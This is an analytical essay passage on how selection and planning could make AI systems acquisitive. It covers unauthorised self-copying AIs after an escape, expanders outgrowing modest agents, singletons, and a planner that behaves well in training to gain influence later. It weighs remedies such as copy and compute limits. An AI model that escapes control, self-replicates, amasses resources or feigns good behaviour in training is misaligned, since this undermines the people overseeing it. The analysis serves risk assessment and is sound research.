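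Rana and Singh propose that regulators add an "evolvability risk assessment" to their existing checks, covering both the model and the whole system around it. For unauthorised copies, the most informative measurement would be how many further copies each one produces. If the average is 0.8, a single escape leads to five copies in all, including the first, before the population dies out. If the average is above 1, the population can grow without any help.

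The average alone could mislead, so investigators would also need to record which copies hold the most resources and whether their successors gather as much. Suppose 100 unauthorised copies leave 80 successors, 60 from the half with the most computing power and 20 from the other half. Copies in the richer half then average 1.2 successors each, and those in the poorer half average 0.4. If successors resemble their parents and these rates persist, the total falls from 100 to 80, stays at 80 for another generation, and then rises to about 90, with all but about three from the richer line. For the first two generations, an observer who counted only the total would think the outbreak was under control.

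## What competition adds when the competitors can plan

In the example of the unauthorised copies, the poorer line dwindled because its members did nothing about it. Copies that could plan might notice that their line was shrinking and start gathering as much as their rivals. Selection would then have less effect, because it depends on variants behaving differently.

Carl Shulman took this idea furthest in 2012. He imagined two civilisations that begin to spread through an otherwise empty universe at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians can spread at almost full speed if they wait to use what they have claimed until they reach the most distant galaxies within range. The Locusts would therefore not take nearly everything, even though they never stop to make anyone happy.

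### Saving first and spending later

The same reasoning applies to two trading programs that each start with 100 units of money and can increase it by 10 per cent a round. The expander values growth for its own sake, while the planner wants to pay for calculating decimals of pi. If both reinvest everything for 50 rounds, each ends with 11,739 units, and nobody could tell them apart by their behaviour until the planner spends its money on the calculation.

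If the planner had instead spent 2 units on pi in every round for each 100 it held, it would have grown by 8 per cent a round and finished with 4,690 units, having already spent 1,148. Spending the remaining units on pi would bring the total to 5,838, about half of what it could spend by waiting. Waiting therefore serves the planner's own goal better, whether or not it has a rival.

If all long-range planners reason this way, selection does not tend to replace them with agents that value growth for its own sake. This is reassuring about what eventually happens to the resources, but not about acquisitiveness, because both programs gather as fast as they can for 50 rounds.

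Shulman thought the remaining handicap would be tiny. Spacecraft settling new stars would have to carry a vast store of technical information anyway, and instructions to make people happy later might add one part in a billion to it. If this slowed travel by a trillionth, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind over ten billion light years. In an endless universe even that small lag would eventually be decisive, but the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies out of reach.

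### What makes the planner fall behind

The planner waits only if its horizon is long enough. Suppose that it values a result one round later at γ times the same result now. Waiting a round multiplies its money by 1.1, so it gains by waiting only if

1.1γ > 1,

which requires γ to be above about 0.91. A planner with a γ of 0.92 saves until the last round, but one with a γ of 0.90 spends everything at once and drops out of the competition.

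Some goals also need early spending. A planner that wants to keep a group of people safe can't leave them unprotected for 50 rounds and start looking after them at the end. How much this matters depends on whether the expense grows with the planner's wealth:

| What the planner does | Holdings after 50 rounds | Share of the two programs' money after 50 rounds | Share after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
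| Reinvests everything | 11,739 | 50% | 50% |
| Pays a fixed 5 units a round | 5,920 | 34% | 33% |
| Spends 2 units per 100 held | 4,690 | 29% | 14% |

A fixed expense sets the planner back early on, but the planner's share then settles at a third. An expense that grows with the planner's wealth permanently lowers its growth rate, so its share keeps falling. Protecting a stable human population might resemble the fixed expense. Scruples about means are more like the second kind, because a program that refuses to cheat its customers gives up some profit however large it grows.

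The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses such handicaps in a talk, *Can goodness compete?* (2025). He uses Paul Christiano's term "strategy-stealing" for the idea that an agent with good values can copy whatever its rivals do and differ only in how it finally uses the proceeds. Besides scruples and people who need protection, he mentions worry about value drift, a gradual change in an agent's goals. An agent that wants its successors to share its goal must check each new design before trusting it with money. A rival that would accept any successor can skip the checks and improve faster.

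If the careful agent skips them too, it may lose its goal without losing any wealth. Suppose each redesign has a 1 per cent chance of turning a program whose goal is to spend on pi into one whose only goal is to grow, and the change is never reversed. The chance that the program still has its original goal is 61 per cent after 50 redesigns and 37 per cent after 100. Shulman pointed out that computers can compare copies and correct errors far more reliably than animals can. That protects a goal against copying errors, but a redesign is a deliberate change, and there may be no correct version to compare it with.

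### Hanson's frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) had reached a bleaker conclusion about colonists who also plan. In his model they launch seeds, which are craft that settle an empty star system, grow there and launch seeds of their own. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty system, so whoever lands first keeps it.

Suppose that each colony at the leading edge launches a million seeds and two of them survive. The number of colonies doubles every generation, so some colonists could launch a little sooner or aim a little farther, lose more seeds and still maintain their numbers. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new leading edge. If N is the number of seeds a colony launches and A is the number it must launch for one to survive, the colonists who stay in front are those who maximise

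x/T, subject to N/A ≥ 1,

where x is the distance from one landing to the next and T is the time between them. At the maximum N equals A, so each colony leaves just one successor at the edge and the colonists have turned all their growth into speed.

Hanson's colonists are patient. They value an investment equally whether its returns arrive early or late, as long as those returns keep pace with the wave of settlement. They first put everything into local growth, then launch nearly all their seeds when the local growth rate has fallen to the rate at which a seed loses value through delay. This closely resembles Shulman's policy of saving first, except that the colonists use what they have saved for more expansion.

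Hanson and Shulman disagree mainly about what happens behind the frontier. Hanson assumed that colonists' values vary or mutate enough for selection to work on, and that colonists who fall behind keep the preferences of their ancestors at the edge, so they hurry after the wave instead of building anything lasting. Shulman's Eudaimonians have a goal that leads them to stop and settle once catching up is hopeless. In reply, Hanson accepted that agents who held a large part of the frontier at the start could do this, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

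The number of generations matters as well. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, notes that settlement distances in Hanson's model are small, which allows enough generations for evolutionary pressure to work. A probe that crosses directly to a distant galaxy has few ancestors. If faster colonists have a 1 per cent advantage in each generation, their ratio to slower ones rises by only about 10 per cent in ten generations, but about 21,000-fold in a thousand. A firm can revise its software every night, so AI systems on Earth could have thousands of generations. Shulman's argument may therefore be more reliable for the settlement of galaxies than for AI.

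Hanson expected the first wave to leave some resources behind, and compared it to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves the thick trunks. In his model, the trunks are resources that grow too slowly to interest colonists in a hurry. Slower colonists with other aims could follow and use them. His model omits these later waves, along with property rights and other forms of coordination between colonies.

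### The case for a single coordinating power

Bostrom worried that competition would gradually eliminate the things that make life worth living. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he imagined software minds handing over one function after another to specialised modules because the modules are more efficient. The economy might keep growing with nobody left to enjoy it. In another of his scenarios, people remain, but play and conversation disappear because they give no competitive advantage. Such a future can arise without any of these people wanting it, if those who spend less on leisure gradually outcompete those who spend more.

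He argued that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which traits succeed. In the case of the two trading programs, for example, an authority could take 2 units per 100 from the expander in every round. Both programs would then grow by 8 per cent, and the planner could pay for pi in each round without losing its half share.

The authority must be strong enough to collect from everyone. Bostrom (2006), in *What is a singleton?*, used "singleton" to mean a world with one decision-making agency at the highest level, and argued that a good singleton would solve coordination problems that many independent agencies might be unable to solve. Hanson partly agrees. He wrote in a message to an online mailing list (Hanson, 2003) that without unified control nobody can take over evolution in the long run. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008),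 he wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era.

Some races can be stopped without a singleton. Carlsmith distinguishes races that all the participants would prefer to avoid from conflicts with an agent that wants the race itself. Two planners burning galaxies to overtake each other, one to make paperclips and the other to create happiness, would both gain from an enforceable agreement to slow down. A Locust would gain nothing from one, because it wants to burn resources to expand for its own sake. Other agents would have to restrain it by force, and Carlsmith is unsure how easily they could defend themselves in space.

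A singleton also makes the danger from planning worse. Tarsney showed that a planner's reason to seek power is most predictable when it has a real chance of total control, and building a single supreme authority creates that chance. Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, but if an acquisitive planner captured one, it would face no competition and could keep everything.

### Selection among the parts of one system

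A group of AI safety writers who draw on the work of Forrest Landry argue that selection would act even on a single AI system that controlled everything and had no rivals. In their view, the system's parts would form a population. They consider a fully autonomous AI, one that can maintain itself without people. Its hardware wears out, so some parts must build replacements for others. The parts store different code and differ slightly in construction. Any variant that happens to help its own part last longer, or leads to more parts of the same kind, will become more common.

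They add that a central controller could not prevent this, because it would have to foresee how an enormous number of changing parts would affect a disorderly world. A second controller could check the first, but then something would have to check the second. They expect selection to favour conditions that suit hardware, including many that would kill people.

Critics objected that a system could store the same reference code in every part and restore any part that differed. If three copies each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of a particular error, the chance that at least two share it is about three in a trillion, so a majority vote would almost never go wrong. One critic said that evolution requires more than a feedback loop, because it also needs a population whose less competitive members die out or lose influence. Another thought the effect might be too weak to notice within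 the sun's lifetime.

The defenders answered that correcting a flipped bit is easy, but a system that keeps learning has no fixed reference for what its code ought to do. They also argued that evolution would occur if even one of quadrillions of variants ever had an advantage. The first argument is good, but the second shows only that there would be some selection, which could still be far too weak to overcome the system's own corrections. Their estimate that people would die out within a few hundred years relies partly on extrapolating the growth of energy use, and they admit they have not calculated the rate of evolution.

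Selection inside one system seems more plausible when the system arranges it. Suppose the system runs 1,000 repair programs and every year replaces some of them with copies of those that complete the most repairs. One program regularly orders more spare parts than it needs. Because it never runs out, it completes more repairs and leaves 5 per cent more copies than the others at each replacement. Its descendants will be in the majority after 142 years, or after 142 days if the system replaces programs daily. The central system is breeding the programs, and it has a breeder's usual weakness of measuring only the trait it selects for, in this case repairs, so hoarding spreads unmeasured.

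The system could avoid the problem by installing one approved program everywhere, but then it would lose an easy way to discover better programs. Some people think that a singleton that suppressed all competition among its parts would decay. A careful planner could instead test new programs separately and check how they get their results before copying them. So whether a single optimiser escapes selection depends less on whether it has rivals than on how it decides what to copy and how much of its own workings it can inspect.

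### Remedies that fail against the wrong mechanism

Each source of acquisitiveness has a remedy that can do little about the others.

| Source | Remedy | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Limit the goal, and make gathering costly to the agent | Rivals with larger goals outgrow the agent |
| Reinforcement learning | Train on tasks where gathering doesn't pay, and penalise it there | A planner may behave well in training to gain influence later |
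| Blind selection | Control which systems can copy themselves | One planner can gather a great deal without making copies |

A planner with a modest goal stops acquiring when another unit is no longer worth what it takes to get, as in the earlier stopping-point calculation. Suppose 99 such agents stay at their chosen size while one expander of the same size grows by 10 per cent a round. After 49 rounds the expander holds more than all the others together, just as the acquisitive systems became a majority in the unsupervised population. This happens without any fault in the 99, whose developers may have designed them perfectly.

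The modest agents might also start gathering more. If the expander can take what they have, each needs more resources to defend itself, so gathering remains worthwhile up to a higher level. A limited goal removes much of the reason to gather resources in a peaceful world, but it doesn't remove the need for defence when another agent is a threat.

Better training can remove a habit like that of the key collector, which kept picking up keys it could not use, but the same training could leave a planner's acquisitiveness unchanged. A system trained on tasks where gathering is useless learns to tell when resources help, and they nearly always help a planner with a large enough goal. Penalties can deter such a planner, but only while they stay in force.

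Controlling copying is the natural defence against blind selection, and the controls have to cover people who copy software as well as software that copies itself. They would not have helped with the key collector, which was a single trained agent. They also don't stop one long-running program from buying data centres, since a program can grow without being copied, by running faster or hiring other systems.

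A limit on the number of copies would therefore be too narrow to protect the 99 modest agents. A limit on the total computing power any one agent controls would also catch an expander that grows without copying itself. Somebody would have to measure that power, including any the agent rents through other companies, and enforce the limit even against an agent that had planned for the inspection.
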